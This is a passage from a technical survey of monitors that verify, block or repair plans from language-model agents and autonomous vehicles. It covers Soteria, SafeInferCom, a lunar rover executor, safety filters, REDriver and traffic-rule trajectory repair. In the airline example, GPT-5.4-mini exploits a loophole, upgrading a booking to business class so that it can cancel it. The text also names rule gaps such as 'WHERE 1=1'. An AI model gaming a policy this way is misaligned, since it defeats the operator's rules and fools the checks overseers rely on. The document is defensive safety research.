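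Studies comparing feedback with fresh attempts have had mixed results. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), feedback from a verifier beat fresh attempts by about 14 percentage points on one set of test problems. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on tasks without randomness, where fresh attempts did as well as feedback. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) found no reliable difference on visual planning puzzles. With the same text limit per puzzle, fresh attempts solved 40.6% and feedback with images solved 39.1%.

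The images did help the model correct the fault they showed. It cleared that fault in 175 of 417 first revisions, compared with 70 for fresh attempts. But 132 of those 175 revisions failed elsewhere, so only 43 solved the puzzle. Detailed criticism is probably most useful when correcting one error doesn't expose or create another. Fresh attempts are simple, so anyone building a feedback loop should test them first.

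### Soteria: checking the plan, then each call

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, check a plan before execution and then check each call as it happens. A language model first translates a written policy into logical formulas, and people correct the result and add missing rules. This took a few hours for each of three test sets. One airline rule requires the agent to confirm, before it cancels a reservation, that the passenger has not flown any part of it:

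$$\forall c\in\text{Cancel}\ \ \exists c'\in\text{NoFlown}:\quad c'\prec c,\quad \text{reservation}(c')=\text{reservation}(c),\quad \text{result}(c')=\text{true}.$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are tool calls, and $c'\prec c$ means that $c'$ comes first.

In Soteria, the planner writes its plan as a small program with branches. For example, the program might cancel a booking made within the last 24 hours and refuse otherwise. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path obeys the policy. In one example, the plan looks up a booking, checks its age and cancels it without checking whether any of its flights have already been flown. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model receives the rule that failed and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and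 lists the unproven rules as warnings.

The model that carries out the plan may still depart from it, so a second monitor compares each proposed call with the record of earlier calls. If the model tries to cancel without first checking whether the flight has been flown, the monitor blocks only that call, not the whole plan, and sends back the reason so the model can check and try again.

Some rules require checking the whole plan, such as a rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. As with Schneider's audit log, blocking calls cannot ensure that the agent does this later. Dafny can prove that the plan includes the later step, because plans contain no loops and every path ends. Since the agent may stray from the plan, Soteria also checks for unmet obligations when the task finishes.

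He and colleagues tested four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks involving files, documents and terminals. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. In each case, the table compares Soteria with the best of four alternatives: no monitor, a language model that judges each call, and two monitors that enforce written rules.

| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best alternative | Retail: Soteria | Files: best alternative | Files: Soteria |
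|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Agents under Soteria broke no rules in any of these tests, while every alternative had violations. That result is less impressive than it looks, and less informative than the success rates, because the monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that score the run. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

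Much of the largest gain came from getting the model to act at all. Without a monitor or a verified plan, Opus 4.6 passed 23 retail tasks to a human and made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With Soteria, it made the change in all of them. On the 43 file tasks, however, Opus completed 13 without a monitor, five of them without breaking a rule, but only eight with Soteria. The most common violation in these tasks was writing a file without the required checks, so some of the completions lost with Soteria may have been harmless.

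He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 32% |
| With verification and retries | 46% | 32% |
| With a library of verified procedures as well | 50% | 38% |
| With the monitor on each call as well | 60% | 62% |

Verification before execution added little until the second monitor made the agent follow the rules. The plan still seems to matter, since AgentSpec, which blocks calls without offering a plan, reached 50% and 36%. With GPT-5.4-mini, though, Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is uncertain. Over five runs with up to three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

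The retries worked well. With the library of procedures, 33 of 68 plans passed at the first attempt and 65 passed within the budget. Without it, 14 of 60 passed at the first attempt and 38 within the budget, and the remaining plans often needed a redesign that the model didn't find. The experiments don't compare retries that use Dafny's diagnostics with fresh attempts, so it is unclear how much the messages contributed.

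Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and rarely more than eight, a delay that would be acceptable in most conversations. The cost per airline task rose more noticeably, to between 1.7 and 6.7 times that of an agent without a monitor.

### SafeInferCom: checking while the model is still reasoning

Soteria waits for a complete plan, but a reasoning model writes out many provisional ideas before it answers, and it can find a valid plan and then discard it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, check for this during the reasoning. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" trigger a check:

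1. The program pauses the model and saves its exact state.
2. In a temporary branch, it asks the model to write down the plan implied by the reasoning so far.
3. A validator tests that plan.
4. The program discards the branch and restores the saved state.

If the provisional plan is valid, the program stops the model and uses the plan. If the plan is safe but incomplete, the model continues. If an action breaks a rule, the program adds the failing step and why it failed to the model's reasoning. If three checks in a row find the same violation, the program prompts the model to reconsider its whole approach.

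Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of one open model on 500 problems from five planning domains. They compared SafeInferCom with up to three rounds of ordinary feedback on complete plans, and with a version that only stopped the model at the first valid plan.

| Method | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model | Mean time, 32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One attempt | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% | 132 s |
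| Feedback on complete plans | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% | 151 s |
| Stopping at the first valid plan | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% | – |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% | 130 s |
| SafeInferCom with feedback on complete plans | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% | 116 s |

Model sizes are in billions of parameters. Earlier feedback alone was not consistently more successful than later feedback: it was slightly better with the largest model and five points worse with the middle one. Using both worked best at every size, and with the largest model it was also faster than a single attempt. Unsafe provisional plans also recovered sooner, after about two further checks instead of four.

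Part of the gain came from stopping the model before it abandoned a valid plan. In one domain, the largest model had found a valid provisional plan and then abandoned it in 27 of its 32 failures. The 83% success rate in a single attempt shows how much language models had improved since Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that such models couldn't plan.

The comparison leaves out fresh attempts without feedback, which did so well in Stechly and colleagues' tests. A conventional search planner solved all 500 problems, so a language model makes more sense where no such planner is available. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, the largest model's success rate rose from 34% to 52% with SafeInferCom and to 61% with both kinds of feedback. Using both generated about six times as much text as a single attempt.

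SafeInferCom is only partly planner-agnostic. The validator checks only the plan, but the rest of the system has to read the model's reasoning, pause it and restore its state, which many commercial models don't allow. The extracted provisional plan matched a human reading at 87.5% of 128 checkpoints. A wrong extraction may trigger an unnecessary correction, but it can't get an invalid plan accepted, because the program uses the same plan that the validator approves.

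### A guarantee for any planner, on the Moon

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, prove a safety guarantee without assuming anything about the planner. Their simulated rover maintains unattended equipment near the lunar south pole. In one mission, a module in a power unit has failed, the recorded spare is broken too, and the only working replacements are in units that are switched on. Removing one of these modules causes permanent damage to its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes.

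The executor, the program between planner and rover, marks each fact as true, false or undecided in a record $\kappa$. It starts from a few trusted facts, and only measurements can change it. The planner's claims and the inventory list cannot. The executor then applies a different test to each kind of action:

$$\text{allowed}(a,\kappa)=\begin{cases}\text{no precondition of } a \text{ is false in } \kappa, & \text{if } a \text{ is reversible},\\[2pt] \text{every precondition of } a \text{ is true in } \kappa, & \text{if } a \text{ is irreversible}.\end{cases}$$

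The rover may therefore reach for a spare that might not be there, because a mistake would only waste time, but it needs permission before it removes a module from a live unit. When an irreversible action depends on an undecided fact, the executor finds the measurements that would settle it with the fewest resources, takes them and calls the planner again.

The theorem states that no irreversible action ever starts with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes. The proof is an induction, like the one for Pek and colleagues' car: $\kappa$ starts out correct, each update keeps it correct, and an irreversible action needs its confirmation. This relies on several assumptions:

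- The trusted starting facts are true.
- Actions change only the facts listed as their effects, and measurements change nothing.
- Other facts stay the same, except for a listed set, such as breaker states, that the executor reads before every action. These don't change between the reading and the action.
- A measurement is correct whenever it gives a definite answer. An inconclusive one leaves the fact undecided.

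Of the 5,537 simulated sensor readings, 40 (0.7%) were wrong. In separate trials with artificial sensor errors, no hazardous action occurred at error rates up to 2%. Hazardous actions occurred in two of 1,000 trials at 5% and four of 1,000 at 10%. The errors in these trials were independent, so a fault that corrupts several readings together could do more damage.

In 58 runs, a language model acting as the planner proposed an irreversible action too early 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23. Under a looser rule that allowed any action not known to be impossible, 36 runs included a total of eight hazardous actions.

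The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rover will finish its task, since a planner that never proposes anything would also satisfy it. A separate theorem states that every run ends with either a confirmed goal or a justified stop, provided that the planner always finds a valid plan when one exists, actions have some chance of success and the mission remains solvable. Nobody can prove the first condition for a language model. Of the 58 runs, 48 succeeded and four stopped because Earth refused permission or could not reply in time. In the other six, the planner gave up.

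The mission clock stopped while the model was reasoning in these tests, so waiting for the planner used no mission time. A typical run included 744 seconds of planner calls, and Earth set after 925 seconds in nearly all the missions. The safety guarantee holds for any delay, since the executor checks the clock before it acts. But more missions would probably end unfinished if the clock kept running.

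### Hazards missing from the specification

A verifier tests a plan only against written rules. If a kitchen robot's rules don't mention that a pan may be hot, the verifier will pass a plan to hand the pan to a child, and retries won't help. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, count omitted constraints among the causes of unsafe behaviour, and Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude such constraints from their guarantee. Detailed feedback might make omissions more harmful, because it pushes the planner to satisfy only the written rules.

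The lunar rover's task model had such an omission. Huang and colleagues class picking up and putting down an object as reversible because the rover can normally undo both. But the rover sometimes dropped objects, and in five of the 58 runs an object ended up where the rover could not retrieve it. The theorem still held in all five because the model did not count a drop as an irreversible action.

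He et al. publish all their formulas, so readers can check them for gaps. The airline policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount without checking which applies, so an agent could apparently pay $100 for a delay. A database rule requires every deletion command to contain a WHERE clause, which selects the rows to delete. The clause "WHERE 1=1" satisfies the rule but selects every row.

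In one of their test runs, GPT-5.4-mini, running without a monitor, used a loophole to handle a request to cancel two reservations. It upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. He and colleagues describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the agent checked for flown flights, but none of the 24 airline formulas appears to forbid the upgrade. An agent that made the check and looked up the upgraded reservation could probably still cancel it. The run got full marks because cancellation was the benchmark's expected outcome, so neither the task score nor the violation count would reveal the missing rule.

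## Altering a plan inside the monitor

Sending a plan back only works if the planner finds a better one in time, and the lunar rover's planner failed to in six of 58 runs. A monitor that repairs the plan itself doesn't need a new one from the planner. Like an edit automaton, it changes the rejected output, but the vehicle must also be physically able to follow the repaired plan. A natural starting point is the smallest change that makes the plan safe, because it keeps as much of the original plan as possible.

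### The smallest safe change

A safety filter makes this kind of change to one action at a time, such as the steering or throttle command for the next fraction of a second. It leaves a safe action alone and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1 .$$

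Here $a$ is the proposed action, $s$ is the current state, and $\varphi(s,\hat a)=1$ means that a verification method has shown $\hat a$ to be safe in that state. As with Pek and Althoff's invariably safe set, the system must also be able to stay safe afterwards. The verification method may produce false rejections but must not miss hazards.

There are two common ways to write the safety condition. One uses a control barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter limits how quickly $h$ may fall, for example with the condition $\dot h\ge-\gamma h$ for some positive constant $\gamma$. Suppose a robot is $d$ metres from a wall and the filter can directly set its speed $v$ towards the wall. With $h=d$, the condition becomes $v\le\gamma d$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 m/s from 10 metres away and up to 2 m/s from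 4 metres. At 10 metres, the filter would cut a request for 7 m/s to 5 m/s and leave a request for 3 m/s unchanged. Real vehicles can't change speed instantly, and finding an $h$ that allows for this is hard, especially when obstacles move.

The other way uses model predictive control. The filter searches for a sequence of actions that ends somewhere the vehicle can stay safe. Only the first action has to be close to the proposed one, and the rest work like Pek and colleagues' fail-safe trajectory. The filter can change the first part of the plan, whereas their monitor can only accept or reject it.

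### When the filter finds no solution

The optimization has no solution if no action passes the check in the current state. In theory, this never happens to a system that starts with a safe action available, by the same induction that applies to Pek and colleagues' car. In practice, it can happen if a gust of wind is stronger than the model allows or an obstacle appears where the sensors had detected free space. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee for the predictive version when obstacles move.

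Rounding errors can also leave the optimization without a solution, as happened in experiments by Krasowski and colleagues. Making the smallest change adds to the problem because the closest safe action usually lies right at the limit of what is allowed. In the experiments, very few safe actions remained after a few unsafe proposals in a row. The researchers suggest choosing an action slightly inside the limit instead, which changes the proposal a little more than necessary.

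A filter therefore still needs a fallback. It can continue with the last action sequence that passed, or switch to a simple fail-safe controller.

There may also be more than one closest safe action. If a car is heading straight for a pole, swerving left and swerving right may be equally small changes, and the average of the two hits the pole. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assuming that the set of safe actions is convex, which means that any mixture of two safe actions is also safe. Engineers often meet this condition by using only a convex part of the real set. In the pole example, they might allow only the swerve to the left, but then the car has no safe action available if something blocks that side.

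### Comparing small changes with other safe actions

Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, which changes an unsafe action to the closest safe one, with two alternatives. Replacement runs another safe action, either chosen at random or supplied by a fail-safe controller. Masking prevents the agent from choosing an unsafe action. In this report's terms, projection is repair and replacement is substitution. Masking requires changes to the agent, so a planner-agnostic monitor can't use it.

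They tested all three on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a drone, which could move in a vertical plane, at a fixed point. The agents used five versions of common reinforcement learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each. Agents without protection continued to break the safety limits even after their performance had levelled off, while agents with any of the three methods never broke them.

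On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required intervention much less often than projection. Both methods improved when the agent lost reward for each intervention. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless an engineer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

A random action may have beaten the closest one because the agents learned with the safety method already in place. By the end of training on the pendulum, most of them no longer triggered it. The benchmark therefore mainly shows which method helps an agent learn, and is weaker evidence of which one best corrects a finished planner. If a finished planner plans slightly too much speed, reducing the speed slightly would probably work better than substituting a random safe action. The two tasks also only require staying in place,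 so they don't test whether a small change helps a vehicle reach its destination.

### Later tests of safety filters

Markgraf and colleagues examine how projection can hinder learning through a problem they call action aliasing. In the earlier example, the filter reduces requests for both 7 m/s and 20 m/s to 5 m/s at ten metres from the wall. Both requests then earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell that 7 m/s was nearly right. A common remedy is to add a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, here 2 m/s for the first request and 15 m/s for the second.

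The experiments compared placing the filter outside the agent, which then learns as if the filter were part of the world, with placing it inside the agent's network, so that training takes the filter's calculations into account. Aliasing did more harm with the filter inside. With suitable remedies, the internal filter could match or beat the external one, but it requires changing the learning algorithm.

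*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter is permissive enough and the agent trains with it, the best policy the agent can learn performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy. The theorem doesn't apply to a planner trained without the filter, which is the usual case for a monitor that has to work with any planner.

All of these results assume that the filter's safety condition is correct. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, tested a filter whose barrier function was itself a neural network. In simulation, a wheeled robot with this filter stayed safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs. Such a network typically learns to satisfy the barrier condition at sampled states, with no guarantee that it does so between them.

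Their own method avoids last-minute corrections. Before the robot sets off, they collect plans from the planner and verify each one for a range of starting positions and disturbances. During operation, the robot follows the verified plan closest to the new proposal. This is substitution, but like the filter, it is meant to stay close to the planner's proposal. With a vision-language model as the planner, 16% of 50 runs were safe when the robot followed the proposals directly, while the verified plans were safe from every starting position in the tested range.

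Verification happens beforehand, and took 101 seconds in one wheeled-robot example and 2,153 seconds for a more detailed model of a drone. The library also has to contain a plan close to each proposal. If each plan drawn for the library has a 5% chance of being close enough to a particular proposal, about 60 draws give a 95% chance of including one that is. A library could work well in a warehouse, but a car in traffic meets too many different situations.

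### Measuring how close a plan comes to breaking a rule

A filter corrects the next action, but many traffic rules concern several seconds of driving. A car at a stop sign has to stop before the line and wait there before moving on. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) repairs whole trajectories to follow rules like this. It uses rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, and gives each plan a robustness score. The score is positive if the plan obeys the rule and shrinks as the plan gets closer to breaking it.

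If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the plan never exceeds 85 km/h, the score is 5. More complicated rules combine simple scores:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Both A and B | The lower of the two scores |
| Either A or B | The higher of the two scores |
| Always A | The lowest score for A at any time in the plan |
| A at some point | The highest score for A at any time in the plan |

The scores can mix units. Being 5 km/h below the speed limit or 5 metres from a stop line gives a score of 5, although one margin may be much easier to lose than the other.

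REDriver repairs a plan when its score falls to a chosen threshold, even if the plan still obeys the rule. This leaves some room for error in the predictions about other road users.

To decide what to change, REDriver calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each variable, such as the car's speed or its distance from the stop line. This is the score's gradient. The lowest and highest of several numbers are awkward to differentiate because they can switch abruptly from one number to another, so Sun and colleagues use smooth approximations. For the highest number, the approximation is

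$$\widetilde{\max}(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\frac1a\ln\sum_i e^{a x_i},$$

with $a=10$. The repair then has four steps:

1. Find the earliest time in the plan at which the score drops below the threshold.
2. Calculate the gradient for every variable at that time.
3. Pick the variable with the largest gradient among those that the car can control.
4. Change it by the amount that should bring the score up to the threshold, and halve the change for as long as it makes the score worse.

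The edited trajectory goes straight to the control software. A second module checks commands that aren't part of the trajectory, such as switching on the fog lights.

### Moving one waypoint

Sun and colleagues describe a car approaching a traffic light with a stop line 44 metres ahead. They predict that the light will turn yellow at two seconds and red at eight. If the light is red and the car is within 2 metres of the line, the rule requires the car to slow to under 0.5 m/s within three seconds, unless it is turning right. The plan instead puts the car just past the line when the light turns red.

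The score up to each point in the plan is the distance to the line minus 2 metres. It falls from 42 at the start to 17.17 after four seconds and 6.15 after six. With a threshold of 10, REDriver edits the plan at six seconds. The gradient is 0.5 for the distance to the stop line, so the change is

$$\delta=\frac{10-6.15}{0.5}=7.7\ \text{metres}.$$

REDriver moves the waypoint back 7.70 metres, from 35.85 to 28.15 metres, and leaves everything else unchanged. The mean speeds below follow from the positions.

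| Time (s) | Original position (m) | Edited position (m) | Listed speed (m/s) | Original mean speed since last row (m/s) | New mean speed since last row (m/s) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.01 | – | – |
| 2 | 13.34 | 13.34 | 6.13 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 4 | 24.83 | 24.83 | 5.44 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 35.85 | 28.15 | 5.09 | 5.51 | 1.66 |
| 8 | 44.75 | 44.75 | 3.89 | 4.45 | 8.30 |

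No controller could match both the positions and the speeds in the edited plan. Between four and six seconds, the car has to average 1.66 m/s, although its listed speeds at both times are above 5 m/s. It then has to average 8.30 m/s, faster than any speed in the original plan, and arrive at a listed speed of 3.89 m/s.

The last waypoint is still 0.75 metres past the stop line when the light turns red. The repair raises the score for the first six seconds to 13.85 but doesn't change the part of the plan that breaks the rule.

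The size of the edit is also wrong. The score depends equally on the distance to the stop line and the distance to the junction, which are the same in this example, so its gradient with respect to each is 0.5. Moving the car back increases both distances, so the score rises by one point per metre. A move of 3.85 metres would have reached the threshold exactly.

Sun and colleagues knowingly ignore such links between variables. They treat Apollo's planning and control software as black boxes, and argue that accounting for the links would require an exhaustive physical model, which would amount to rebuilding the planner. That seems too pessimistic, because speed is distance divided by time whichever planner produced the trajectory. A monitor could at least recalculate the speeds and reject an edit that requires impossible acceleration. Making the edited plan comfortable to drive would take more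 work.

The method can still succeed because Apollo keeps issuing new plans. The car slows down in response to the edited waypoint, and a new plan arrives before the car has to speed up to 8 m/s. If the new plan scores too low, REDriver edits it as well. The car could not follow an edited plan to the end, so such a plan would be a poor fallback trajectory, which the car may have to follow after the planner has stopped working.

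### REDriver's results on Apollo

Sun and colleagues ran REDriver with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in simulated scenarios where Apollo usually broke Chinese traffic law. They ran each experiment 100 times. REDriver raised the pass rate above 50% for seven of the 14 rules they tested. They attribute the other failures to the simulator, which lacked features such as fog lights. With the best threshold for each rule, average gains ranged from 30 percentage points for changing lanes to 56 for traffic lights.

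The table shows how much the threshold matters at three junctions. It gives the number of runs out of 100 that obeyed the traffic-light rule, with the share of plans that REDriver edited in brackets.

| Threshold | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| 0 | 73 (5%) | 26 (3%) | 41 (9%) |
| 0.5 | 93 (6%) | 88 (3%) | 53 (9%) |
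| 0.9 | 99 (7%) | 96 (4%) | 42 (8%) |
| 1.0 | 80 (17%) | 35 (43%) | 43 (52%) |

With a threshold of 0, REDriver often acted too late. With thresholds up to 0.9, it worked very well at the first two junctions while editing only a few plans. But many good plans score exactly 1, so at a threshold of 1.0 REDriver edited those too. At the single-direction junction, the share of edited plans rose from 4% to 43%, and the number of successful runs fell from 96 to 35. When a monitor that repairs plans wrongly rejects a good one, it can turn it into a bad one, whereas a monitor that only returns plans uses up an attempt.

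REDriver made little difference at the T-junction, where even the best result of 55 could be due to chance. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo sometimes issued a stop command, which takes priority over the trajectory.

At the other two junctions, Apollo had mostly failed by being too cautious and stopping at a green light. REDriver got the car moving and cut the average journey at the double-lined junction from 71 seconds to 45. The repair improved compliance with the rule, but often by making the car drive less cautiously. The pass rates don't show whether this led to more collisions.

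Checking and repairing a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12. The repairs were usually small, moving the trajectory by less than a metre on average.

### Keeping the plan until the last possible moment

*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of REDriver's inconsistencies by replacing everything after a certain point in the plan. The method also treats the planner as a black box but uses a simple model of how the vehicle moves.

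Their method first finds the time to violation, the moment at which the plan breaks a rule. It then looks for the latest earlier moment from which the car could still comply, called the time to comply:

$$t_{\text{comply}}=\max\{t\le t_{\text{violation}}:\ \text{the car can still obey the rule if it leaves the plan at } t\}.$$

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a stop line 30 metres away, and its plan crosses the line after three seconds. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it can follow the plan for 23.75 metres, or about 2.4 seconds, before it must brake. This is the time to comply, the longest the car can follow the plan and still obey the traffic rule. Pek and Althoff's time-to-react is the equivalent measure for avoiding collisions.

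A rule can often be satisfied in several ways, so the monitor also has to choose one. The stop-line rule holds throughout a plan if any of these statements does:

- The stop line was never in front of the car.
- The car stays behind the line.
- There is no stop sign.
- A traffic light controls the junction instead.
- The car has already stood in front of the line for at least three seconds.

A logical solver picks a statement to make true, starting with those that seem easiest to change according to another kind of robustness score. To produce training data for this score, Lin and colleagues simulate 1,500 possible movements of the car and calculate the proportion that would make a statement true. Using a proportion avoids the mixture of units in REDriver's score.

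The score is only a guide, and the solver's first choice may be impossible. In one of the paper's examples, the solver first tries to make it true that the stop line was never in front of the car. This fails because no manoeuvre can change the past. The solver rules out that option and tries keeping the car behind the line, which is possible if the car brakes.

For each choice, the program then goes through the following steps:

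1. It estimates the time to comply by testing a few extreme manoeuvres, such as full braking, full acceleration and full steering.
2. From that point on, it computes the reachable set of states that the car could occupy while meeting the chosen conditions and avoiding collisions. If the set is empty, the solver tries another choice.
3. It fits a smooth trajectory inside the set by convex optimization.
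4. It checks the new trajectory against the original rule and discards it if it fails.

The final check is necessary because the computed set is slightly too large and may include movements that break the rule. With this check, an error in the search is also more likely to prevent a repair than to let a bad plan through, which affects how much of the repair code a safety engineer has to trust.

If no choice works, Lin and colleagues suggest using either a plan that breaks the rules as little as possible or a fail-safe trajectory. Their method assumes that the part of the plan it keeps is drivable and free of collisions, which another check has to confirm.

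### Repair compared with replanning

Lin and colleagues compared repair with two planners that start again from the car's current state. One turns the rules into a large optimization problem with yes-or-no variables. The other generates many candidate trajectories and tests them in order of cost until one passes. The times below come from one example per kind of violation, and the success rates come from 150 scenarios in total.

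| | Speeding and following too closely | Stop line | Right of way |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time to violation | 2.6 s | 3.0 s | 1.8 s |
| Time to comply | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | 1.0 s |
| Computing time: repair | 127 ms | 88 ms | 193 ms |
| Computing time: optimization-based replanning | 1,708 ms | 699 ms | 2,401 ms |
| Computing time: sampling-based replanning | 1,408 ms | 218 ms | 1,812 ms |
| Success rate: repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
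| Success rate: optimization-based replanning | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Success rate: sampling-based replanning | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

Repair was about 8 to 13 times faster than optimization-based replanning in these examples. The delay matters most in the right-of-way case, where the car had to leave its original plan within one second. Repair took a fifth of that time, but both replanning methods would have finished too late. In the other two cases, either replanning method would have finished before the deadline, although a car that waits until the deadline has to brake hard.

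Repair took 114 milliseconds on average over all 150 scenarios, and less than 200 milliseconds in over 96% of cases. It tended to get faster as a collision came closer, because fewer possible movements remained to search. The sampling-based planner got slower in the same situations, since fewer of its candidates passed.

However, the success rates don't show that repairing a plan is better than returning it. Lin and colleagues compared repair with two new planners that they had adapted to the traffic rules. They couldn't test returning a plan to its original planner with information about the mistake, because there was no such planner. The trajectories came from drone recordings of German traffic in which somebody had broken a rule.

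Approximations also caused many of the replanners' failures. The optimization-based planner can only handle simple shapes, so it replaced the area where two lanes cross with a larger polygon. This often left no room for a valid plan, and two-thirds of the planner's attempts in the right-of-way scenarios failed. A similar approximation of the stop line also caused failures. For speeding and following too closely, where the shapes are simpler, all three methods succeeded in about 98% of cases.

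The sampling-based planner's standard curves are poorly suited to a full stop, and its cost function ranks gentle trajectories first even when the car needs to brake. In the right-of-way example, none of its first 270 candidates passed, and it had to generate 5,508 before it found one that did. A planner that received "stop before the junction" as a constraint could start with trajectories that stop there. If it also planned in only a tenth of a second, sending a rejected plan back might be as fast as repairing it.

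Repair also relies on approximations, which contributed to its 25% failure rate in the right-of-way scenarios. The solver must satisfy a rule in the same way throughout the plan, so it can miss a solution that switches between two ways. The reachable sets are also less accurate where lanes cross at an angle. In some of the recordings, no lawful trajectory existed from the starting point, so no method could have succeeded.

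### Is the latest point the best one?

Lin and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the whole plan from the start. Computing time and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) are averages, and lower is better for both.

| Violation | Computing time, latest point | Computing time, from the start | Jerk, latest point | Jerk, from the start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speeding and following too closely | 120 ms | 179 ms | 123.7 | 160.9 |
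| Stop line | 91 ms | 115 ms | 90.6 | 102.2 |
| Right of way | 181 ms | 117 ms | 34.1 | 27.2 |

Keeping the first part of the plan helped with the first two violations, but replacing the whole plan was faster and smoother in the right-of-way scenarios, where the search for the latest point took longer because so few lawful trajectories existed. Much of the method's speed therefore seems to come from the reachable sets rather than from keeping part of the plan. When Lin and colleagues replaced these sets with a random search, the average time rose to more than 400 milliseconds for the first two violations, and in the right-of-way scenarios the search never finished within a second.

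Waiting until the latest point also leaves little room for error. In the stop-line example, a car that waits 2.4 seconds can stop only if it brakes at the full 8 m/s². If the road turns out to be slippery, it will cross the line. If the monitor assumes braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to stop and has to leave the plan after 1.75 seconds. Lin and colleagues suggest a stricter limit of this kind as one way to get better trajectories, and it would also provide a safety margin.

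The system was tested in a Volkswagen van running Autoware, with a planner that ignored the formal traffic rules. As the van approached a stop line, the planner produced a trajectory that crossed it, and the monitor repaired the trajectory. The van stopped just in front of the line but waited about five seconds instead of the required three, because processing the sensor data slowed the computer, which also had to plan, check and repair trajectories.

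## Why a separate checker can be easier to certify

Running the monitor on its own computer might have prevented the Volkswagen van's delay at the stop line. More importantly, a separate monitor might let engineers certify a vehicle without certifying its planner.

To get a system certified, its maker has to give an independent assessor enough evidence that it is safe. Test driving alone can hardly provide enough. *Certified Control* cites an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers, who cause about one per 100 million miles. Any change to the software weakens this evidence, because the old version drove those miles.

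Mathematical proof also takes a lot of work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and verifying it took about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years. A planner can be far larger, and if it contains a neural network, engineers may not be able to write down precisely what the network should do.

The argument for certifying a separate monitor instead has five premises:

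1. Only plans that pass the check, or a trusted fallback, can reach the controls.
2. Checking a plan is simpler than finding one.
3. Engineers can therefore build the monitor to a higher standard than the planner.
4. The monitor does not fail for the same reasons as the planner.
5. The evidence for the monitor stays valid when somebody changes the planner.

If all five are true, the safety case depends only on the monitor, the fallback and whatever those two rely on.

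### Only checked plans or a trusted fallback can run

Stahl and colleagues placed the Supervisor between their race car's planner and controller, with no direct connection between the two, so every trajectory must pass through it. Other designs enforce the check less strictly. Autoware's validator publishes rejected trajectories by default, and Mosaic's emergency braking bypasses the check. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that publishes a verdict for other components to act on. If such a monitor crashes, it publishes nothing, so the controller must treat a missing verdict as a rejection.

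The fallback needs the same care. After a rejection, the Supervisor's software can return to an emergency trajectory from an earlier step. According to *Basics* in the Trajectory Supervisor documentation, this is safe only if the emergency and driving trajectories coincide for a certain time, and the software doesn't check that they do. If the driving trajectory drifts left while the stored emergency trajectory keeps right, the car will no longer be on the emergency trajectory that passed the check when the software switches to it.

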